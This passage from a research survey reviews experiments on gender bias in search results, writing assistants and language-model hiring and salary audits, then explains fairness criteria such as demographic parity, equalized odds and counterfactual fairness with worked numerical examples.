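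Metaxa and colleagues also showed people results with different proportions of women and people of colour, then asked about their impressions of the occupation and whether they would belong in it. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, biased results lowered people's sense of belonging but had very small effects on their beliefs about who does the job. A lower sense of belonging might keep someone out of an occupation even if she knows exactly how many women work in it, but it would take a study of actual career choices to establish this.

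Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, got much larger effects by choosing occupations that most Americans don't know, such as chandler, draper, peruker (wig maker) and lapidary. They showed 130 people mock search pages on which either 90 or 50 percent of the workers were men. After a balanced page, 58 percent of answers named a woman as more likely to have the job, compared with 31 percent after a male-dominated page.

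Most of that difference came from the balanced pages. People initially assumed that the workers were men, and the male-dominated pages barely changed this assumption. In a second experiment, with 137 people, pages with 90 percent men did shift answers toward men, but pages with 70 percent women shifted them about three times as far toward women.

The pages also affected a hiring decision. Participants saw photographs of one man and one woman and had to pick one for the job. Those who had seen a balanced page chose the woman about 24 percentage points more often than those who had seen a male-dominated one. The effect was even larger in a further experiment with 128 people, which compared pages with 70 and 10 percent women. But the decision was hypothetical, and participants had little to judge the applicants by except their looks and gender, whereas an employer with their CVs would have better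 evidence.

### Pictures compared with text

In *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), 423 Americans each looked up 22 familiar occupations, such as astronaut, poet and social worker, and uploaded a description of each. Some used Google Images and others Google News, while a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated which gender they most associated with an occupation, from −1 for women to 1 for men. The session took about 35 minutes.

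Ratings in the image group were on average 0.06 further from zero than in either other group, or about 3 percentage points if the scale is read as a share of the workforce. The difference was much larger for some occupations. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 after searches for text and −0.62 after searches for images. People who had read news texts gave almost the same ratings as the control group.

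One likely reason is that text can omit a person's gender, which photographs rarely do. The images participants uploaded were much more gendered than the texts. But when Guilbeault and colleagues compared only gendered uploads, the ratings were still stronger after images (0.41) than after texts (0.35). This comparison is less reliable than the main one because participants chose what to upload, and people with strong associations may choose differently.

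The result for text doesn't show that a chat model's stories are harmless. A news report can describe an engineer's work without a pronoun, but a story about a nurse usually refers to the nurse as "she" throughout.

How long the effect of the images lasts is also uncertain. Participants gave each rating straight after choosing a picture, so the effect may have occurred only because the picture was fresh in their minds. Guilbeault and colleagues also gave them the psychological association test described earlier, in a version that measures how strongly people link men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group showed a stronger association than the control group, and was the only group that still did three days later. But it did not differ significantly from the text group, and Guilbeault and colleagues call the test's results only suggestive.

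### Why the results differ

Differences in what people already knew probably explain most of the gap between the largest effects and the null result. Someone who has never heard of a peruker has only the search page to go on, and learning from it is reasonable if the pictures are representative. Everyone in the oven experiment had already met the idea that women belong in the kitchen, so three more pictures could add little. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation, noting that they tested whether errors activate an old stereotype, while Vlasceanu and Amodio tested whether pictures create a new one.

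The amount of exposure differed too. Guilbeault and colleagues had people search for 22 occupations and collected a rating for each, which gave them many more chances to detect a small effect than a single page would. The oven experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as theirs.

The outcomes also differed in how closely they related to what people saw. People who saw pictures of male astronauts rated how male they thought astronauts were, whereas people who saw errors such as a mislabelled oven gave opinions about women's competence, which is a much less direct link. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also asked who uses ovens and found no significant change there either. No experiment has varied familiarity, exposure and outcome one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

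The risk of changed beliefs is therefore greatest where output is the user's main source of information, as when a teenager asks about an occupation that nobody in the family has had. A single picture that repeats a well-known stereotype is unlikely to change many minds, though it may still upset people. All of these experiments used search results, so applying their findings to chat models or image generators requires some caution.

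### Stereotypes in people's own writing

A writing assistant can have an effect without changing anyone's beliefs, because its users may adopt its words. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 university students to write a career plan for a fictional graduate. Each student received a short biography of the graduate, and the biographies differed only in whether the name and pronouns were male or female. Some students wrote alone. Others had help from Llama 3.3, an open language model, which had hidden instructions either to go by the graduate's experience and skills or to suggest stereotypically male careers for men and stereotypically female ones for women.

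A classifier then labeled the sentences in each essay as agentic (about independence and achievement) or communal (about warmth and cooperation). An occupation counted as stereotyped if more than 60 percent of its American workers shared the graduate's gender.

| Condition | Agentic sentences, essays about men | Agentic sentences, essays about women | Stereotyped occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 75% | 63% | 45% |
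| Neutral assistant | 68% | 64% | 39% |
| Biased assistant | 72% | 48% | 71% |

The biased assistant changed the language of essays about women but had no significant effect on the language of essays about men. The gap in the students' essays was 24 points, about 70 percent of the 34-point gap in essays that the biased model wrote by itself. Each cell had only about 20 essays, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the drop for women was significant compared with both other conditions. Most of the students were men, and the gap was just as large among essays written by men.

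Even without an assistant, students described women in less agentic terms than men. This gap nearly disappeared with the neutral assistant, although the difference between the two conditions may be due to chance. The neutral assistant was also skewed toward male-dominated occupations, which it recommended to about two thirds of the men and two thirds of the women when it wrote alone.

The experiment shows that a stereotype can pass from an assistant into text that people submit as their own. It does not show that the students came to believe the stereotype, since they may have accepted a suggestion just to finish the task. Because the model was instructed to stereotype, the result is weak evidence of how much an ordinary assistant would do so. In an earlier German study by Wambsganss and colleagues, which Hossain and colleagues cite, neither the assistant's suggestions nor the students' text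 had measurable gender bias.

Removing bias from the assistant may not remove it from what people write, though. Baumler and Daumé (2026), also cited there, had people write stories with a program that suggested the next word. Stereotyped suggestions made the stories more stereotyped, but suggestions against the stereotype did not cancel the writers' own tendency to stereotype.

In the essay experiment, the biased assistant could harm the graduate in the biography, who never sees it and so can't complain. None of the 42 students who used the biased assistant reported anything unusual about its suggestions, and on average they rated its influence on their career recommendations slightly lower than users of the neutral assistant did. Comparing the essays about men and women revealed the problem, but a developer who waited for complaints would have heard none.

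## What happens when a system scores applicants or advises on pay

A rejected applicant seldom complains that a screening program treated her unfairly, because she can't see how it treated anyone else. According to *The Resume Paradox* (2023), Amazon noticed in 2015 that an experimental CV-screening tool disadvantaged women. The company abandoned the tool, and the story became public in 2018.

Researchers can test for this kind of allocative harm without waiting for complaints, by giving a system the same application once as a man's and once as a woman's. They have tested dozens of language models this way, and their results seem to conflict, with some studies finding that the models favour women and others that they favour men.

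### How an audit experiment works

The audit experiment began as a test of people. Economists sent employers identical CVs under different names and counted the invitations to interview. Testing a language model is much cheaper, so the numbers are larger. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), each of thirteen models judged 48,048 pairs of applications, one from a man and one from a woman. The result is a callback gap in percentage points:

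gap = [P(yes | man) − P(yes | woman)] × 100

In an invented example, a model judges 1,000 pairs of applicants, each made up of a man and a woman. It treats both applicants alike in 960 pairs, accepts only the man in 15 and accepts only the woman in 25. The gap is 100 × (15 − 25)/1,000, or −1 point, a slight preference for women. This gap could easily be due to chance because it comes from only 40 pairs, although the same proportions in 48,000 pairs could not easily be explained that way.

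Some systems also give the same document different scores from one run to the next. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports this for identical CVs in a test of two commercial recruitment platforms. An applicant whose score drops after she changes the name on her CV therefore has only weak evidence of discrimination.

An audit's result can depend on how the auditor signals gender, whether the auditor has the model score each CV alone or choose between two, and who writes the CVs.

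### Audits that disagree

An, Huang and colleagues created about 361,000 fictional résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills, and gave them names that suggested a gender and a race. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored the résumés from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores, An and colleagues report in *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025).

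GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the five, scored women about 0.45 points higher than men on average. The gap was much larger among Black applicants (0.68 points) than among white applicants (0.22 points), partly because Black men scored 0.30 points below white men. Brookings also reports that some systems particularly disadvantaged Black men in simulated résumé screening.

A cutoff can turn score differences of less than half a point into noticeable differences in pass rates. If an employer advances everyone who scores at least 80, about 35 percent of applicants pass. White women would pass 1.4 percentage points more often than white men, and Black men 1.4 percentage points less often. A score gap of 0.3 points can have this effect because roughly 5 percent of applicants fall in each one-point range near the cutoff.

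In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado ran the swapped-CV test described earlier on 22 models. The models chose the woman in 56.9 percent of 30,690 decisions, and every model favoured women. A model that judged only the CVs would pick the same CV before and after the swap, so it would choose the woman once and the man once. The woman won both times in more pairs of decisions than the man did, and the difference was about 14 percent of all pairs (2 × 0.569 − 1 = 0.138).

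When the same models rated each CV on its own from 1 to 10, the advantage for women was negligible. Two sound CVs for the same profession may deserve nearly the same score, so a bias too small to change a rating much can still decide which one is chosen. Bai and colleagues, in the study described earlier, likewise found more bias in choices between two people than in judgments of one. In Rozado's study, most models also tended to pick whichever candidate came first in the prompt, so an employer using such a model would have to consider the order of the CVs as well as the names on them.

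The same model can lean in opposite directions in different audits. All 22 models in Rozado's audit favoured women, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *FAIRE* (2025), however, Claude 3.5 Haiku put the man first about 63 percent of the time, with an average rank of 1.37 for men and 1.63 for women, where 1 is the better of two places. GPT-4o-mini put the woman first about 75 percent of the time in the same test.

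Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, found the widest variation between models. For 332,044 real advertisements from an Indian government job portal, they asked six mid-sized open models which of two equally qualified candidates to interview, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X". Ministral chose the woman in 1.4 percent of its recommendations and Gemma in 87.3 percent. Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs.

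The models received no CVs, only the advertisement and the two titles, so the result is a better measure of their gender associations than of how they would handle real applications. The sensible response to such a question is to decline to choose, but even Llama 3.1, which declined most often, did so in only 6 percent of cases.

Two further studies reported a disadvantage for women. Guilbeault and colleagues' study, in which ChatGPT's résumés made women younger and less experienced, also found that ChatGPT rated older men higher even when it started from the same information, according to Stanford University (2025). An audit in which all the applicants are young would miss a bias against older women. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) found that leading models discriminated against women, particularly in male-dominated or highly unequal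 occupations.

### Opposite gaps that cancel

Elass and colleagues published a fuller study, *Automating inequality?*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026. They had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the United States, 60 for each occupation and model, changing only the applicant's gender. They then asked the models to score the applicants and suggest a salary. The models included GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1, according to a Russian news report on the study, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026).

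Over all 98 occupations together, women and men received almost the same scores. But where women hold no more than 10 percent of the jobs, they scored about 2.7 percent lower than men. Where they hold more than 80 percent, they scored higher by about the same amount. With invented figures for two occupations, the cancellation looks like this:

| Occupation | Workforce share | Men's average score | Women's average score | Women minus men |
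|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 3% | 75 | 73 | −2 |
| Dental assistant | 93% | 73 | 75 | +2 |
| Both, weighted equally | – | 74 | 74 | 0 |

An auditor who looked only at the last row would pass a system that treats men and women differently in both jobs. The average also depends on which occupations the auditor includes. With the same model, women would come out one point behind if there were three jobs like electrician for every one like dental assistant, and one point ahead if the mix were reversed.

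In both occupations, applicants of the less common gender lose points. If employers followed such scores, women would find it harder to become electricians and men would find it harder to become dental assistants, which would help preserve the gender split the model learned.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi had already found something similar. They adjusted each model's threshold so that it chose the woman for half of all the advertisements, and then measured how unevenly it still spread women and men across occupations. Their measure was the dissimilarity index:

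*D* = ½ Σ | *w*ᵢ/*W* − *m*ᵢ/*M* |

Here *w*ᵢ and *m*ᵢ are the numbers of women and men chosen in occupation *i*, and *W* and *M* are the totals. The index gives the share of either group that would have to change occupation for women and men to be distributed the same way across occupations. If a model chose women for 30 of 100 construction jobs and 70 of 100 care jobs, it would choose equal numbers of women and men overall, but *D* would be 40 percent. The actual models scored between 21 and 38 percent.

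In a hiring simulation by Elass and colleagues, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screen in occupations that are less than 10 percent female. This gap is more serious when fewer people pass. If half of the men pass, 45.2 percent of the women do, which is about nine-tenths of the men's rate. If only 10 percent of the men pass, 5.2 percent of the women do, which is about half the men's rate.

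Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, argues in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that the cancellation explains why earlier audits contradicted one another. It probably explains some of the contradictions. For instance, Gaebler and colleagues, whom Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi cite, found that models rated women more highly for schoolteaching jobs. An audit limited to those jobs can't show how the same models would treat women applying for construction jobs.

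But cancellation can't explain the results of An and colleagues, because they found an advantage for women in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs. The kind of signal may matter, since An and colleagues used names while Elass and colleagues mainly stated the applicant's gender. However, the preference for women grew stronger when Rozado added a field stating each candidate's gender, which counts against that explanation. The cause of the remaining disagreement is unknown, because the models also differed in age, the tasks differed in form, and no audit has varied all these things one at a time.

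### From the wording to the score

A model can affect an applicant's chances before any employer sees the application. The résumés that the six models wrote for women more often stressed friendliness and willingness to help colleagues and take on extra duties that rarely lead to promotion. Elass and colleagues then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender and trained a classifier on the remaining text, and it identified the intended gender 81 percent of the time.

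Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) cautions that this figure applies to the experimental text and doesn't measure how well employers can tell a real applicant's gender. Men's and women's real résumés do differ in language, though. *The Resume Paradox* examines millions of American workers' résumés and finds that larger gender differences in language went with smaller gender pay gaps. So gendered wording need not mean lower pay, and a classifier's success at identifying gender is not by itself evidence of harm.

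The scores provide more direct evidence. Elass and colleagues found that the models could score the same document differently when only the stated gender changed, and that the wording the models had chosen also affected the scores. If a woman uses a model to help write her résumé and an employer uses a model to screen it, she may therefore lose points for both the wording and her gender.

This limits what an employer can achieve by hiding names. In Rozado's study, the preference for women disappeared when "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" replaced the names and each label stood for women as often as for men. But the models that wrote his CVs were told to leave out gender cues. If a model knows the applicant's gender when it writes a CV, deleting the name afterwards doesn't change the wording. Applicants still have a reason to use such models, because the platforms that Privacy International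 tested scored generic AI-written CVs higher than human-written ones, even though the AI-written ones lacked obvious information.

Giving the models detailed information about education and experience made the résumés of men and women more alike but did not remove the bias in scoring. Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing. Asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 percent regardless of occupation. This increase was over seven times the gap in the most male-dominated jobs, and in female-dominated jobs it added to women's existing advantage. Carrasco Farré considers this result important because, in his experience, many companies rely on such instructions to correct bias.

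### Advice on pay

When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the six models recommended salaries that were on average 1.6 percent lower for women than for comparable men. On a monthly salary of 5,000 dollars, that is about 79 dollars a month, or nearly 950 dollars a year. The gap could reach about 186 dollars a month in occupations with especially unequal pay between men and women. Antipov reports that when the prompt gave names instead of stating gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, while GPT 5.4 recommended more.

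Researchers at Harvard and MIT studied 86,000 AI responses and found that the same job candidate got very different salary advice depending on gender, according to Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026). A woman who takes the suggested figure as objective may ask for less at an interview, unaware that a man would have been given a higher one, and end up with lower pay even if no employer discriminates.

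When a woman and a man have matching qualifications, the natural baseline is to recommend the same salary to both. An applicant deciding what to ask for needs to know what the work is worth to an employer. Women earn less than men on average, so a model predicting a stranger's salary would make smaller errors if it took gender into account, but this accuracy defence does not justify using gender to advise her.

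Carrasco Farré points out that 1.6 percent is far below the actual pay gap, but this doesn't show that the models make pay fairer. The overall pay gap includes differences in occupation and experience, whereas the audit compared applicants with matching details. To find out whether a model's advice is more or less equal than an employer's offers, one would need to compare it with offers to men and women who do the same work and have similar backgrounds.

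A system can also affect pay by steering people towards different jobs. After Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi equalised the overall numbers of women and men chosen, most models still picked women for lower-paid jobs. Llama 3.1 chose women for jobs that paid about 9 percent less than those it chose men for, and for Ministral the difference was about 57 percent. Llama 3, however, chose women for jobs that paid about 16 percent more. The models' choices also varied with working conditions. Llama 3.1, for example, was more likely to recommend women for flexible jobs and men for jobs with night shifts or frequent travel.

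### What people would have decided

A gap in a model's scores shows that it treats men and women differently, but not that applicants would fare better without it, since the alternative is usually a person with biases of their own. Few of these audits gave the same applications to human recruiters. An and colleagues compare their results only with earlier studies of people, and conclude that the models' biases differ markedly from those typical of people.

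People can judge the same résumé differently depending on the name on it. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers read a résumé under the name Emily or James, knowing that AI had helped write it. Emily's reviewers were 22 percent more likely than James's to question whether the applicant could be trusted, and they doubted the applicant's competence twice as often. One of them suspected Emily lacked the skills for the job, while one of James's reviewers thought he had just needed a little help.

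A field experiment by Avery and colleagues provides the most useful comparison, because it measures outcomes with and without an AI tool. Human evaluators rated women lower than men, but the gap closed when they also saw the applicants' AI scores. Women were also less likely than men to complete their applications, but this difference shrank when applicants knew that AI would assess them. A survey suggested that women expected more bias from human evaluators than from AI.

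Avery and colleagues also calculated that the tool would have to be substantially biased against women before it led to less gender diversity than hiring without AI. So if an employer finds a small bias in a system, removing the system would not necessarily help women. But the result concerns one tool, and the evaluators still made their own assessments. A system that scores women lower in male-dominated jobs might give evaluators a reason to do the same.

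In another direct comparison, language models were more likely than people to develop biases from early hiring results. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports on a hiring game that researchers from Princeton and the University of Chicago gave to models after earlier tests with people. The candidates belonged to four invented ethnic groups and were all equally likely to succeed in any job. After one bad result with a doctor from the Tufa group, human players tended not to hire another Tufa as a doctor, so they never found out that the first result was bad luck. The game did not involve gender, but it suggests that a system that learns from its own hiring results could acquire a gender association that was missing from its training text.

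Sometimes a model carries out a human preference. About 2 percent of the advertisements in Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's study stated which gender the employer wanted, and the models largely complied. The employer introduced the bias in those cases, and an audit that used only neutral advertisements would not detect that the models follow such requests.

### From invented applicants to real ones

With invented applicants, researchers can hold everything but gender constant, which is impossible with real people, but the applications may be unrealistic. The studies by Rozado and by Elass and colleagues used CVs written by language models. In actual hiring, a commercial product may also add its own instructions, filters and rankings to a model, and a recruiter may overrule the result. Elass and colleagues worked only in English and with the American labour market, and did not measure how often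 real employers reject women.

It is therefore risky to use an audit to estimate how many jobs are affected. An and colleagues estimate that biases like those of GPT-3.5 Turbo could affect about 820,000 white women, 190,000 Black women and 150,000 Black men in the United States, even if employers used such tools only for entry-level jobs. The estimate applies one model's scores and one cutoff to the whole labour force. Employers use different models and cutoffs, and some of their biases would offset one another.

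Biases in hiring decisions would offset one another less if many employers used the same system. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4 million real applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers that all used algorithms from the same vendor. More applicants were rejected everywhere they applied than would be expected if the employers' decisions were independent.

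The study also found disparities that cancelled each other outside the laboratory, though by race rather than gender. Earlier work had pooled all of a vendor's data and found little disparity. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, by the standards of American employment law, and found that 25.87 percent of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the algorithm disadvantaged Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figure was 14.74 percent.

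If an employer's records show that fewer women than men pass the screen for a position, this does not prove that the algorithm responded to gender, because the women who applied may have had different qualifications from the men. An audit experiment avoids this problem by changing only the signs of gender on real CVs. An employer can use its records to find the positions with unequal pass rates and then run an audit on those positions.

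## Choosing a fairness criterion

An employer whose screening system passes fewer women than men has to decide what should be equal for the two groups. It could equalise the overall pass rates, the pass rates among qualified applicants, or the share of selected applicants who turn out to be qualified. Each option is a fairness criterion, and a system can rarely meet all three.

The examples below use an invented pool in which 400 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women are qualified. For now, we assume that nobody disputes who is qualified.

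### Ignoring gender

The simplest criterion keeps gender out of the decision. If *x* is everything the system knows about an applicant except gender, then

decision = *f*(*x*).

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls leaving gender out of a model's inputs "fairness through unawareness". This prevents the most direct harm, marking a woman down because her form says "female", but it does little if the rest of the form contains proxies for gender, such as the name of a women's college.

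Ignoring group membership can even introduce unfairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that wants to charge aggressive drivers more. Aggressive drivers tend to like red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver's liking for red cars equals the driver's aggressiveness, plus 2 points for members of that group. An insurer that knows a driver's race can subtract the 2 points and charge for aggressiveness alone. If it ignores race, it must base its prices on the liking for red cars, so it overcharges the whole group.

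### Demographic parity

Demographic parity requires a system to select the same share of men and women:

P(selected | man) = P(selected | woman)

This criterion addresses the harm of one group getting less of something, whatever the reason. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) considers it well suited to employment and admissions, where equal proportions may be desirable or legally required.

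In the invented pool, a perfect selector takes the 400 qualified men and the 200 qualified women. This fails demographic parity because it selects 40 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women. Selecting 300 of each would meet the criterion, but the employer would have to reject at least 100 qualified men and take at least 100 unqualified women. No other equal number would bring the total below 200 errors. For example, selecting 200 of each means rejecting at least 200 qualified men, and selecting 400 of each means taking at least 200 unqualified women.

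Demographic parity also does not constrain which members of each group the system selects. An employer that selected 300 qualified men and 300 unqualified women would meet it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that this can happen without ill will, when a system has too little training data about one group to identify its qualified members.

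### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Hardt and colleagues propose comparing people who are equally qualified. Their criterion of equal opportunity gives qualified men and qualified women the same chance:

P(selected | qualified man) = P(selected | qualified woman)

Each side is a true positive rate, the share of people belonging to a class whom the system puts in that class. The harm here is that qualified people miss out because of their gender. The criterion also works for advertisements if "qualified" means "interested". Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, ask whether a woman who wants to see a football advertisement is as likely to see it as a man who wants to.

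Equalized odds adds a condition about unqualified people, whose chance of selection is the false positive rate:

P(selected | unqualified man) = P(selected | unqualified woman)

A difference in false positive rates matters most when the people selected are penalized. If a program flags applications as fraudulent, a false positive puts an honest applicant under suspicion, and a higher false positive rate for women means that honest women are flagged more often than honest men.

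A perfectly accurate selector meets both criteria because it accepts every qualified person and nobody else. Hardt and colleagues see this as the criteria's main advantage over demographic parity, since an employer can move towards fairness by making the system more accurate.

They also calculated what each criterion would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and comparing racial groups. The imagined lender profits from borrowers whose chance of repaying is above 82 percent. With a single cutoff for everyone, it would keep 99.3 percent of the highest possible profit. Equal opportunity would leave 92.8 percent, equalized odds 80.2 percent and demographic parity 69.8 percent. Equalized odds costs more than equal opportunity because the scores predict repayment better for some groups than for others, and the lender has to give up that extra accuracy. The exact percentages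 mean little for real lending, since the calculation counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is much more common than a default on a new loan.

### Equal precision and the impossibility result

Precision is the share of selected people who are qualified. Equal precision, also called predictive parity, requires

P(qualified | selected man) = P(qualified | selected woman).

Calibration extends this to scores, so that men and women with the same score are equally likely to be qualified:

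P(qualified | score *s*, man) = P(qualified | score *s*, woman), for every score *s*

Kleinberg and colleagues use a stricter version, which also requires, for example, that 70 percent of the people who score 0.7 be qualified. Both criteria address the harm that arises when the same result is weaker evidence of qualification for one gender. If 80 percent of the men on a shortlist are qualified but only 60 percent of the women, a recruiter who notices has a reason to doubt the qualifications of every woman on it.

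Equal precision and equalized odds conflict when the groups differ in the share of members who are qualified. Suppose a system has a precision of 0.8 and a true positive rate of 0.8 for both genders in the invented pool. It selects 320 of the 400 qualified men. Those 320 must be 80 percent of the men it selects, so it selects 400 men in total, including 80 of the 600 unqualified men, a false positive rate of 13.3 percent. By the same steps, it selects 160 qualified women and 40 of the 800 unqualified women, a false positive rate of only 5 percent.

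Chouldechova gives the general formula, where *p* is the share of the group that is qualified:

false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate

The false positive rate is (0.4/0.6) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 0.133 for men and (0.2/0.8) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 0.05 for women. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but a different *p*, their false positive rates must differ unless the system makes no false selections. A better algorithm can shrink the gap but cannot close it while any false selections remain.

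An employer can equalise any two of the three rates and let the third differ. Each pair of percentages in the table lists men first, then women.

| What the system equalises | Men selected (qualified) | Women selected (qualified) | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and true positive rate | 400 (320) | 200 (160) | 80%, 80% | 13.3%, 5% | 80%, 80% |
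| True and false positive rates | 380 (320) | 240 (160) | 80%, 80% | 10%, 10% | 84%, 67% |
| Precision and false positive rate | 150 (120) | 200 (160) | 30%, 80% | 5%, 5% | 80%, 80% |

The last option rejects 280 of the 400 qualified men just to lower the men's false positive rate to the women's. Chouldechova warns of such losses and suggests that letting precision differ between groups is better in at least some cases.

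Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated, qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and unqualified people do too. All three can hold only if the system predicts perfectly or the groups have the same share of qualified people. Meeting all three approximately requires data that approximately fit one of these exceptions. The proof applies to human judges as well as algorithms.

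Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both claims could be true, because 51 percent of the Black defendants and 39 percent of the white defendants in the data had reoffended. A critic can therefore nearly always find a criterion that a system fails, so it is more useful to ask whether the failure harms anyone in that case.

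### If "qualified" was itself judged unfairly

Equal opportunity, equalized odds, equal precision and calibration all depend on a record of who is qualified, and that record can be wrong. Chouldechova notes that the COMPAS data missed offenders whom the police never caught. In hiring, the record often consists of past managers' ratings.

Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 women are actually qualified, as are 400 of the men, but managers wrongly marked half of those women as unqualified. The records still show 400 qualified men and 200 qualified women. A perfect selector would take 400 of each. Judged by the records, it selects every qualified man and woman, so it meets equal opportunity. But it also selects 200 of the 800 women marked as unqualified, or 25 percent, and none of the men marked as unqualified. Because these rates differ, enforcing equalized odds on these records would rule out the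 perfect selector.

Now suppose that the managers judged everyone correctly but the files of 200 qualified women are missing. The records then cover 800 women, 200 of them qualified. On these records, the perfect selector takes 40 percent of the men and 25 percent of the women. It meets equal opportunity and equalized odds but fails demographic parity. Of these three criteria, equal opportunity is the only one that the perfect selector meets in both cases.

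Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that training a classifier to make as few errors as possible on biased records, while satisfying equal opportunity, can produce the classifier that is most accurate on the true data. Equalized odds and demographic parity achieve this under narrower conditions. So even an employer who cares only about accuracy may have a reason to adopt a fairness criterion.

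The conditions for equal opportunity are strict too. The best classifiers for the two groups must select the same share of people and make errors equally often. The advantaged group must be large enough, the labels can't be too noisy, and the managers' mistakes about qualified members of the other group must be random. If managers mainly underrated mothers, the women they rated as qualified would not be typical of all qualified women, and the proof would not apply.

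Records can also be correct but reflect an unjust history. If many women in the pool lack qualifications because employers refused to train them, the labels marking them as unqualified are accurate, and equal opportunity does not correct for the employers' refusal. Kusner and colleagues make this point about police records, in which people from heavily policed neighbourhoods have more arrests even if they break the law no more often than others.

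They propose counterfactual fairness instead. The decision about a person must have the same probability as it would have had if that person had belonged to the other gender. For a woman with the record *x*, this means

P(selected if a woman | *x*, woman) = P(selected if a man | *x*, woman),

and the same must hold for men. Both sides of the equation concern the same actual woman. The right-hand side covers more than a change of name on her CV, because as a man she might also have had different training and jobs.

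To apply the criterion, a developer writes down a causal model of what gender influences and how, then uses each person's record to estimate background factors that gender did not influence, such as talent. The system bases its prediction on those factors alone. Even a perfect prediction can be unfair under this criterion. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, a prejudiced employer turns someone away, and the person later fails to repay a loan. A bank that correctly predicted the default would violate counterfactual fairness, because the prejudice helped cause the default. The criterion therefore fits Hellman's objection to compounding past injustice.

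Its main weakness is that data alone cannot show whether the causal model is right. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations that most people would judge differently. In one, the most accurate credit score uses a person's group, or a proxy such as the languages spoken at home. In the other, the most accurate score uses only income, which directly affects repayment. Group, score and repayment are related in exactly the same way in both situations, so no test of the three can distinguish them.

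A system that satisfies counterfactual fairness may also select people who would have been qualified in a fairer world but are not qualified now. That makes sense for admission to a training programme, but not for choosing who performs surgery.

### Surgeons, nurses and 397,340 biographies

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known test of equal opportunity for men and women in AI, published as *Bias in Bios*. The task was to infer people's occupations from text about them, as recruiters do online. They collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. They removed each biography's first sentence, which stated the occupation (such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse"), and trained three classifiers to infer it from the rest. One used only which words occurred, another averaged the words' vectors, and the third was a neural network that processed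 the words in order.

The simplest classifier correctly identified 71 percent of the male surgeons but only 54.5 percent of the female ones. Women were 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test biographies but only 11.6 percent of those it correctly identified. Across occupations, the smaller the share of women, the worse the classifiers did at identifying women compared with men, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.86. In mostly female occupations, the classifiers did worse at identifying men.

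To see how much of this came from explicit signs of gender, De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped the pronouns and titles in the test biographies and removed the first names. The predicted occupation changed for between 4.6 and 12.2 percent of the biographies, depending on the classifier. Some female rappers, for example, were classified as models until their biographies used male pronouns. The swap tests less than counterfactual fairness requires, because it leaves unchanged everything else that might have been different if the person had been a man.

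They also tested the criterion of ignoring gender, by training the classifiers on biographies without first names, pronouns or titles. The gaps shrank and overall accuracy stayed about the same, but the correlations between the gaps and the share of women were still between 0.71 and 0.74. Another classifier could still identify gender correctly from the remaining text about two thirds of the time, in a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The words that best predicted gender included "women", "husband" and "mother".

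Part of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in work, since male and female surgeons may have different specialties. The harm would remain, because a recruiter who relied on the classifier would still overlook more of the women. However, the experiment did not involve recruiters, and its classifiers are much simpler than today's language models.

A lower true positive rate for the smaller group makes an existing imbalance worse. If a classifier recognises 80 percent of 850 male surgeons and 60 percent of 150 female surgeons, it finds 680 men and 90 women, so the share of women falls from 15 percent to 11.7 percent. De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that the underrepresented gender's share always falls when that gender has the lower rate. The new ratio of women to men equals the original ratio multiplied by the women's rate divided by the men's, here 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

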